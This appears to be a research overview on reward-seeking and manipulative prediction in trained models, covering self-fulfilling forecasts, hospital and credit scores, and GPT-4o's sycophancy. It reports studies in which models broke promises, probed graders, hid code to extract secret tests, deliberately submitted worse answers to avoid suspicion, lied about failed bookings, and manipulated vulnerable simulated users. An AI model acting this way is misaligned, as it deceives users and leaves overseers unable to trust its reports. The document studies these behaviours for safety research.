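1. They pick a choice with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program.
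2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents in which the grader prefers double quotes, and as many in which another party, such as the users, prefers single quotes. The documents imitate news articles, company memos and academic papers.
3. They train one copy of the model they are testing on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary programming tasks and compare how often each uses double quotes.

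If the first copy used double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but models often suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The method also needs two parties who disagree. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style.

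Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model, taken during the reinforcement learning that built its capabilities and before any safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the opposing party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to what they read. The grader's gap rose clearly on two of the four main tests, but the rise was smaller or uncertain on the other two.

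The next experiment tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. In the test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
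|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents. So the model was dishonest to begin with, and the documents made it behave honestly as long as it believed that the grader wanted honesty. A second test, in which the model can falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

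These results favour Christiano's side of the earlier argument, since training seems to have strengthened a general strategy of working out what earns reward. They don't refute Turner's prediction, because a model that breaks a promise to finish its task hasn't interfered with the reward signal.

### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that cheated on programming tasks by editing the files that tested their work. On one choice of programming style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had adopted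 cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' particular cheats, so both models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit test files.

As another check, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. But on the other three tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

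The o3 result comes from a single training run, and most of the tests are short. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it didn't absorb the documents. The gap also doesn't show why a model follows its grader, since a model that values approval for its own sake would get the same result as one that seeks approval to avoid being retrained. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds other possible motives, such as wanting to be deployed regardless of reward.

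### Reasoning about grading

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined the written reasoning of models from the same o3 training run. They looked for "metagaming", which means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario the model has been given. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training included no alignment tasks. The model never made that remark on capability tests, but its broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased there too.

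Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose on a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. Incentives made a difference. In one test, the model finds out that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above a threshold. As training went on, it reasoned more about being evaluated, but not in a version where scoring below the threshold blocked deployment.

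The model's behaviour didn't always get worse as it reasoned more about grading. In a test that gives the model a chance to lie to a safety board about its survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during training but ended about where it began.

Later training, including safety training, had uneven effects. By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% on the test with falsified reports. It had barely changed on an impossible programming task (62.1% to 58.3%) and had risen from 23.5% to 54.5% on the test where high scores block deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large fall means the model stopped reasoning about its graders or only stopped writing that reasoning down.

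Unwritten reasoning of this kind does occur. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the model never mentioned grading. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which suggests the representation had been helping it earn reward.

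### From particular habits to a general objective

A forecaster that has learned to exaggerate its forecasts for start-ups may or may not also distort its forecasts of a fuel shortage, where a higher score requires a lower forecast. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a similar kind of generalisation at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude on invented documents about 52 errors made by reward models, which are networks that imitate human ratings and supply the reward in training. According to the documents, reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower ratings to answers that recommend seeing a doctor.

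Reading about the errors had little effect on how often the model exploited them. Marks and colleagues then used demonstrations and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit 47 of the 52. It also began to exploit the other five, which this training had never rewarded. When it read about new errors in a news article while answering an unrelated question, it exploited those too. In one example, it read that reward models give higher scores to text formatted as computer code, and it formatted its answer about solar panels that way.

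As in the earlier calculation with w and h, training made the model act on something it could already work out, in this case because the documents had supplied the knowledge. But Marks and colleagues were trying to create a model with this objective, and they used demonstrations to show it what to do before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows that training on some rewarded behaviours can produce a general objective, but not how often this happens by accident. A forecaster would also have to work out for itself which forecasts move events, whereas the documents described each error explicitly.

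### Interfering with the grader

A model that follows its grader could go further and tamper with the reward. In 2024, Denison and colleagues tried to produce such tampering with a carefully designed sequence of training tasks that began with flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that Denison and colleagues found tampering only in very rare cases.

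Since then, models have often probed or evaded the checks on their work. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the o3 checkpoints searched for or read the grader itself in up to a third of attempts. They also describe recent cases from other evaluators. METR, which tests models before release, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". These cases are closer to cheating in an exam than to changing the recorded marks, because none of the models rewrote its own reward. But they show that models now take steps that Denison and colleagues' models would have needed for tampering, such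 as finding out how the grading works.

### Learning to influence users

Williams and colleagues' own experiments are closer to forecasts that change events, because the reward depended on how the model's words affected its users. They trained language models on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the current model talked to many of these users, who rated the conversations. The next update then made well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The ratings reflected any effect the model had on the user, so this training could reinforce influence, as policy gradients can.

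In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, but it has the same structure as the start-up example, in which an output changes what someone does and the result raises the reward.

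In another setting, the model tries to book a ticket but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although most of the initial model's responses were harmless and it explored only through random variation in what it wrote. Small variations that earned slightly better ratings were apparently enough to start the process. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimise over as many as ten exchanges, training became too unstable to produce significantly more harm than optimising over one or two.

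The model could also learn to manipulate only certain people. In a therapy-like setting, 2% of users gave good ratings to a model that encouraged their harmful habits, and their background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users and to give everyone else sensible advice. It then scored about the same as before training on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

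This makes it less reassuring that influential questions are only a small share of a forecaster's work. If one question in 50 resembles the start-up question, that share is also 2%. A forecaster could learn to exaggerate on only those questions if something in them marks them as influential. But it would probably learn much more slowly than a model trained on simulated users' ratings, because the expected gain on each start-up forecast is only 0.04 points and the scores are noisy, while a simulated user's rating could change from bad to good.

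Neither remedy that Williams and colleagues tried was reliable. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, although it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

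All the users were simulated, so the results don't establish how often real people would reward such behaviour.

### Scores for events that a model controls

In the experiments that come closest to testing the scoring theory, a model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is right. A proper scoring rule then scores the confidence. The model can easily control the event it is forecasting, which is whether its own answer is correct. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, its expected Brier score is −0.24, but it can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

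Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proved that adding one point for a correct answer removes this incentive. If the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is then p², where p is the chance of being right, so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. The same bonus earlier gave a forecaster a reason to make an event happen, but here the event is a correct answer, which the developers want. A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way was 62.1% accurate, compared with 63.0% for training on correctness alone. The average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03.

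*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the bonus for correctness is missing or too small. If the Brier penalty counts double, the expected reward for an honest answer is p(2p − 1), which is negative when the chance of being right is below 50%. A perfect score-maximiser would then do better by answering wrongly on purpose. With one point for correctness and an ordinary log score, the threshold is about 65%. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter model on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers removed to make certain questions harder.

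| Reward | Deliberate errors pay if the chance of being right is | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never low enough | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | never low enough | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus double Brier score | below 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus log score | below 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | anything short of certainty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

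Accuracy fell only under the rewards that the model could increase by making deliberate errors. With the two intermediate rewards, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

Ideal-agent analysis was less successful at predicting how far the behaviour would go. On one set of mathematics problems, training on correctness alone gave accuracies between 39% and 53%, but both intermediate rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model had presumably given up on many problems that a perfect maximiser would still have tried to solve. On another set, a perfect maximiser of the double Brier score would probably have given up on many of the hard problems, but the trained model's accuracy on them was 31.9%, compared with 32.3% for correctness alone. Tan and colleagues add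 that Damani and colleagues also tried some exploitable rewards and found no clear evidence that models exploited them.

These experiments show that reinforcement learning on a proper score can teach a language model to make an event more predictable at the expense of what its developers want. But the model could control the event completely by writing a bad answer, without influencing anybody, and that strategy is far easier to discover than a forecast that changes what investors do. The model also didn't need to reason about its score, since a habit of writing "Unknown" would have been enough.

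Two studies of models that predict or describe their own behaviour are harder to interpret. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that training models to predict their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. The models whose behaviour changed least came closest to the answers they were trained to give, so the change looks like a side effect rather than a way of making the predictions come true. *Self-CTRL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow rules they had stated themselves. A predictor that never saw the rules then predicted the models' behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%. The paper attributes this increase to vague rules pushing the models towards more generic behaviour.

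### The missing test on forecasters

No published experiment appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a language-model forecaster on outside events that its forecasts affect. Developers mostly use questions that have already resolved. In *Do Your Own Research*, for example, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a Brier-score reward on more than 2,100 past questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, but its forecasts couldn't affect the outcomes. FutureWorld uses open questions, but a forecast would affect the outcomes of few of them. Hudson simulated forecasts that influence a decision, but didn't use a language model.

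Researchers could run the missing test with simulated investors who respond as in the start-up example. They would also need to train the same model on events that have a 60% chance of happening whatever it forecasts. *AlphaBet* cites work by Bereket and Leskovec showing that GRPO can make models overconfident about chance events because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Without the comparison, this flaw in the algorithm might be the only reason a forecaster drifted towards 100%.

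If the forecaster learned to exaggerate because of its influence, Højmark and colleagues' method could help explain what it had learned. Researchers would train one copy on documents in which investors respond to forecasts, and another on documents in which the start-up's chance is 60% whatever the forecast. An honest forecaster would forecast 60% in both cases. One that had merely learned to exaggerate start-ups' chances would forecast 100% in both, and one that chose its forecasts by their expected scores would forecast 100% only when it believed that investors would respond.

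## Deployed predictors whose outputs affect their data

Many predictors already in use affect the events they predict and later learn from the results. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes these feedback loops as common in medical diagnosis and product recommendation. But researchers have seldom shown that a deployed system learned to steer people because doing so made them easier to predict. Ordinary training can produce influential predictions as a side effect, and the resulting records may look the same as those from a system that learned to steer people.

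### Hospital scores that come true

A hospital's developers typically fit a model to the records of past patients. Doctors use its scores to choose treatments, the hospital records what happens, and the developers fit the next version to those records. This is ordinary training, so the updates don't favour a score for its effect on patients, though the scores can still do harm.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give an example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then treats only the patients with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

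AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumours and that survival rates are as follows.

| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
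| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new policy, yet the model's AUC improves because survival has fallen in the group it already predicted would do worse. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of a harmful model could rise by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. The simulations used no patient data, so they don't show how often this happens in hospitals.

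Comparing forecasts with survival rates would reveal the problem at first, since the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. The paper proves that if a model's forecasts match survival rates both in the old records and after deployment, the change in treatment can't have affected anyone's chances of survival. But once the developers retrain the model on the new records, its forecast falls to 20% and is accurate again. Ordinary retraining has then reached a harmful fixed point, as in the earlier hospital example, without any reward for making deaths predictable.

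The hospital could introduce such a reward by trying several models and keeping the one with the highest AUC after deployment. This outer-loop selection would favour the harmful model above and could also eliminate good models. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulates doctors successfully treating the patients that a published model flags. The model's measured accuracy drops, even though it still identifies equally well which patients would deteriorate without extra treatment.

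Scotland's national health service has used a score called SPARRA since 2006 to predict emergency hospital admissions, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) fitted a new version to records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the old scores. If doctors prevented some admissions, the new model may have learned to predict low risk for patients like those they helped. Liley and colleagues recognise this problem with updating scores already in use.

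The same influence makes it harder to compare versions. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, the new version's group included about 4,000 more who had an emergency admission. The new version may be better, but part of the gap could also come from admissions that doctors prevented because of the old score.

Sometimes the treatment decision hides the outcome that the model needs to learn. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation. Of these, 1,431 died with their chance of recovery unknown, most of them after doctors withdrew life support. Experts reviewed each case and estimated the patient's chance if treatment had continued. At least one expert put it at 1% or more in 913 cases, and all the experts did so in 227. The study concerned human prognoses, but a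 model trained to count every such death as a correct prediction of no recovery would learn the doctors' pessimism as well as the medical factors that affect recovery.

Standard accuracy tests can miss this problem. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on nearly the same group of patients. Two of their networks had almost identical AUCs, 0.882 and 0.884, on patients with known outcomes. On the uncertain cases, one differed from the experts' average estimate by 41 percentage points and the other by 5. However, the network closer to the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. The experts may also have been too pessimistic about the uncertain cases, since they knew that those patients had died.

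### Credit scores that cause defaults

A low credit score can help cause a default, which then enters the data for later scores. To measure how much scores affect defaults, researchers need to compare borrowers who are equally risky but have different scores.

In *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, Duarte and Fonseca found such borrowers using a scoring rule that counts all the credit inquiries from someone's loan applications within 14 days as one. A borrower whose second inquiry comes just after the cutoff therefore scores five points lower, on average, than one whose second inquiry comes just before it, although their credit reports are otherwise similar. The extra counted inquiry raises the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people with earlier negative entries on their records, but has no detectable effect on defaults among people with clean records.

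For the first group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. This is strong evidence that the scores influence defaults, but it doesn't show that any training procedure favoured scores because they caused defaults. A model fitted to past defaults in the ordinary way would have the same effect.

### Recommenders and users' interests

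Recommenders also learn from behaviour they have influenced. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* describes the usual loop, in which a system recommends content similar to what a user chose before, which reinforces the user's existing preferences.

Ordinary training to predict the next click doesn't reward that reinforcement. But if the developers use reinforcement learning to increase engagement over several months, the recommender can earn reward by changing what the user wants later. Selection can have a similar effect even when the updates use only immediate clicks, as the simulated news site showed.

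The Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN provides some field evidence about immediate clicks. For part of a public dataset, the site randomly placed each recommended item on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, found that position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that they detected it in only about half of their random samples of 100,000 recommendations.

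The positions were random, so training can't have selected them for their effect on clicks. The result also concerns a single click, not a lasting change in taste. To test for a lasting change, a site could randomly assign users to a recommender trained on clicks or one trained on long-term engagement, then show everyone the same unpersonalised page after some months and compare their choices. Ordinary viewing records are a poor substitute, because a user's recommendations and choices can grow more alike when the system has merely learned what the user already liked.

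### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT, is a clearer example of training that selected for an effect on people. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

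OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. This time, it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

The reward in OpenAI's update made responses more likely if they resembled ones that users had approved of, whereas hospital models are usually trained to match outcomes. If users liked being flattered, training could select flattery for its effect on them. Williams and colleagues had found the same mechanism with simulated users. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Nobody outside the company can therefore tell how much the ratings contributed.

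User reactions also influenced the decision to release the model. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. This was a form of outer-loop selection, and it favoured the same agreeable behaviour as the new reward.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could discourage flattery that users later regret or tire of. But a longer horizon also lets training reward slower kinds of influence, such as making users more dependent on the chatbot.

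The episode is good evidence that user feedback can select for behaviour that influences users. But the reward throughout was approval, not accurate prediction, so this isn't a case of a system making people more predictable to improve a forecasting score.

### Why records alone can't settle it

Suppose the start-up forecaster always forecast 100%, and 80% of the funding rounds closed. Its records can't show whether the forecasts made the rounds more likely to close or whether 80% would have closed anyway, because they contain no results for other forecasts.

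More varied forecasts don't solve the problem. A good forecaster gives higher probabilities to stronger companies, so its high forecasts will come true more often even if no investor reads them. Gower-Winter and Krempl point out that comparing outcomes between a model's high and low predictions will therefore often detect influence where there is none. Their remedy is to assign predictions at random:

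1. Choose a set of cases whose outcomes are still unknown, and two possible predictions, such as "will close" and "won't close".
2. For each case, toss a coin to decide which prediction to issue, ignoring everything known about the case.
3. Let people respond to the prediction as they normally would, and wait for the outcome.
4. Count how often the event happens in each group.
5. Use a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test, to check whether the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce. If it is, the predictions affect the outcomes.

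Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the predictions go out. If the event happens at rates a and b in the two groups, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases, using the usual 5% significance threshold. For the start-up, forecasts of 0% and 100% lead to success rates of 30% and 80%, so eight companies per group would be enough. With more believable forecasts of 55% and 65%, the rates are 57.5% and 62.5%, and each group needs about 740 companies. Even then, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. Doubling the groups would raise the detection rate to about 80%.

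The test can also miss effects that cancel out in the averages, as may happen if an unfavorable forecast ruins weak companies but spurs strong ones to try harder. Slow outcomes also make the test difficult, since a loan can take years to default.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which doctors or other caregivers have access to a model, then comparing outcomes between patients whose caregivers have access and those whose caregivers don't, because issuing random predictions to hospital patients would often be unethical. Lenders can also randomise the decisions that scores normally influence. *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019) describes an experiment in which a Mexican bank randomly assigned 162,000 credit-card borrowers to annual interest rates between 15% and 45%, and to different minimum payments, for 26 months.

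When a hospital sends an alert for scores above a threshold, researchers can compare patients just above and just below it, much as Duarte and Fonseca did with the 14-day rule. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines how this comparison changes when hospitals recalculate the scores many times during a stay. Researchers may then classify patients by their highest score. But if an alert leads to treatment that stops the score from rising further, the highest score partly depends on the alert, and patients on either side of the threshold may no longer be comparable.

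### Testing whether training selected the influence

All these methods measure whether predictions affect outcomes. To find out whether a system learned to exploit that effect, developers would also have to change what the training rewards.

Developers could train two copies of the start-up forecaster with the same algorithm. They would score one on companies whose investors had read its forecasts, and the other on companies whose investors had read forecasts from an independent source. They would then randomly assign new companies to the two copies. If both copies forecast 60%, they still influence investors, but only as a side effect. If the first forecasts 100% and the second 60%, training has selected the exaggeration because it raised the score.

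For GPT-4o, the equivalent would be to repeat the April training without the reward from users' ratings, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two models flatter people.

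## Whether more capable forecasters move towards manipulation

Only some of the improvements that make forecasters more capable also move their forecasts towards the ones that maximise their score. Today's forecasters might be honest only because they aren't yet good enough to manipulate anything. The convergence claim, as we'll call it, is that as forecasters become more capable, their forecasts on questions they can influence get closer to the score-maximising ones, however developers train them.

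A more capable network may simply get closer to the optimum of its training objective. If developers train the start-up forecaster with policy gradients, and each forecast affects its own funding round, the optimum is a forecast of 100% and Christiano's argument about what training favours applies. If they use ordinary gradient updates on the same outcomes, training leads to a forecast of 60%, so extra capacity should make the forecasts more honest. On past questions, a network that reports its beliefs has the same loss as one that chooses forecasts for their score, so a better fit to the data doesn't favour either.

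A more capable network may also be better at predicting the effects of its own forecasts. A start-up forecaster that had not accounted for investors' reactions could then correct its forecast to 60%, or it could pick 100%. Accurately forecasting an event that the forecast itself influences requires predicting these effects, so strong forecasters will probably be able to do this whether or not they manipulate.

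Finally, a network may learn to search, comparing several forecasts before it gives one. It could rank them by expected score, or look for one that would turn out accurate. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the best predictor of a dataset is likely to choose its outputs for their effects, because systems that do so are more general than collections of rules of thumb. But a forecaster can plan how to find an answer without planning how the answer will affect readers.

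### Choosing among forecasts that would come true

According to one argument for convergence, an influential predictor has to predict a world that contains its own prediction, so to be accurate it must find a fixed point. If there are several, it needs some way to choose, and training might favour networks that choose the one with the best score.

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that phone makers will adopt a new charging standard, and each company wants to adopt it only if the others do. The true probability is 5% after any forecast up to 20%, and 95% after any forecast of 80% or more. In between, it is

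f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25

The three fixed points, 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, have expected Brier scores of −0.0475, −0.25 and −0.0475 respectively. No inaccurate forecast scores higher than −0.0475 here, so the only issue is which accurate forecast the network gives.

An accurate solver could report 5%, 50% or 95%. If it looks for a fixed point by repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts, it tries 50% first and stops there, because that forecast would be accurate. If it starts from a guess of 60% and keeps replacing the forecast with f(p), it gets 65%, 72.5%, 83.75% and then 95%. Starting from 40%, it ends at 5%. A network that selects by score would never report 50%, but 5% and 95% would score equally well.

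The pseudonymous writer interstice once made a similar argument for convergence, but later decided that it fails for gradient descent, for reasons given in the comments on Steven Byrnes's post *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*. Gradient updates move a network only towards the outcomes it observes, so its forecasts settle at the first fixed point they reach, which may not be the best. Poor fixed points remain even as the network's capacity grows without limit, unlike poor local solutions in ordinary training, which disappear.

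The update formula supports interstice's view. At a fixed point, the average of 2(y − p) is zero, so the average update to every parameter is also zero, including any parameters that control which fixed point the network searches for. If a network sometimes reported 50% and sometimes 95%, however, policy gradients would favour the 95% reports, because they score about 0.2 points more, which is five times the gain from manipulation in the start-up example.

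A network that avoids 50% may not be selecting by score, because ordinary training would also move a simple network away from 50%, just as it moves one away from 60% in the bank-run example. An example in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, with fixed points at 30% and 80%, is a better test. If the response is fairly flat around both points, ordinary training can settle at either. A score-maximiser would choose 80%, which scores −0.16, compared with −0.21 for 30%.

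Byrnes agrees with much of interstice's reply but thinks manipulation could arise as a side effect of how a model reasons. Suppose developers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on articles about whichever material it names. The model is choosing between pyrite and hematite, and has learned that articles about pyrite tend to be confusing. It should conclude that naming pyrite will lead to confusing text. Instead, it might treat the confusing text as evidence against pyrite and name hematite, so its answer would depend partly on the text it expects to follow. Byrnes accepts that this is a logical mistake and expects models to avoid it more often than chance. If so, this kind of manipulation should become rarer as models improve.

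Some ways of generating text could have the same effect without a mistake. Suppose the model gives pyrite a 99% chance, followed by any of 500 equally likely articles, and hematite a 1% chance, followed by one particular article. A program that searches for the most probable continuation, including the article, would pick hematite, because each pyrite continuation has only about a 0.2% chance. Sampling from the model's probabilities, as interstice recommends, would give pyrite 99% of the time.

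### Hudson's four routes

Hudson lists four routes to manipulative forecasts besides a gradient through a forecast's influence on the outcome: search, selection pressures other than gradient descent, generalisation from historical data, and training without gradients. Greater capability affects each route differently.

Developers can build a search over possible forecasts into a forecaster, or the network can learn to do one. Better models will probably be better at comparing forecasts, but that doesn't mean they will choose between them by score. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein give a reason why training may instead favour a simpler network that just reports how likely it estimates the event to be. A network that chooses by score must make the same estimate and then do further calculations to decide what to report. These calculations never improve the score on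 past questions. A large network has more capacity for them, which could weaken the simpler network's advantage, but the extra capacity alone wouldn't make training favour choosing by score.

People pay more attention to forecasters with good records, so selection pressures can grow with ability even if nothing changes inside the network. In the start-up example, the best possible gain from dishonesty is 0.04 points per forecast. With half the influence and the same fixed point, it is 0.00125. Doubling a forecaster's influence can therefore multiply the gain by 32, which makes it much easier for customers or developers to favour manipulative versions by accident.

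Whether people select for manipulative forecasters depends on how they compare them. *AlphaBet* chose among checkpoints using events that had already closed, in January and February 2026, so the choice couldn't reward influence over those events. Tournaments score forecasts of events that are still open, but when everyone answers the same questions, a forecaster that makes an event more predictable also helps its rivals. A customer who looks only at one company's past record doesn't see how rivals would have done, so a forecaster that made events more predictable would look better at forecasting.

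Generalisation matters when a model trained on historical data starts to influence events. The historical data don't determine how the model will treat that influence. Hudson and Treutlein point out that the data also don't distinguish a model that only makes the best forecast it can from one that would later act to make its forecast come true. A model that only answers questions has few chances to act this way, but an agent that can send messages or buy things has many more. Some researchers claim that suitable training would prevent such behaviour at any level of capability.

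Several forecasters can also reach a self-fulfilling forecast together, even if each ignores its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking an AI about semiconductor prices, where each AI takes the other's forecast into account. Suppose the phone makers in the charging example follow the latest forecast. If one AI company publishes 60%, a rival that accounts for this publishes 65%, the first company responds with 72.5%, and they soon reach 95%. Neither selects a forecast by its score, and more accurate models would follow this sequence more reliably.

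Capability and manipulation would most clearly increase together in training without gradients. Developers could try many random settings of a network's parameters on live questions and keep the one that scored best. The more settings they tried, the closer the chosen network's forecast would come to the one that maximises the score. This would be an extremely inefficient way to train a large network.

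### How good forecasters are, and what they learned from

Language-model forecasters have reached roughly the level of the best humans. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation.

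In the tournaments Wilson describes, the best bots trailed professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026, before a near-tie that summer. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Much of this progress came without any training on forecasting. The forecasting company Mantic reported in March 2026 that, as far as it knew, the most successful tournament systems used off-the-shelf language models supplied with well-researched background information. When developers do train a model to forecast, they nearly always use events that have already happened.

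| Forecaster | Training questions | Had the events already happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Mantic's model | About 10,000, on events from August 2024 to December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenForecaster | About 52,000, from news articles, plus 2,000 from a forecasting platform | Yes |
| AlphaBet | 1,028 events from Polymarket | Yes |
| Afifi and colleagues' model | More than 2,100 from Polymarket | Yes |
| FutureWorld's models | Up to 500 a day | No |

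*Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes policy-gradient training with a Brier-score reward. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the leading general-purpose models tested.

*OpenForecaster* explains that developers prefer to train on past events because waiting for new ones would delay useful feedback by at least weeks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the paper about the same model, found no notable difference between training on the questions in date order and shuffling them.

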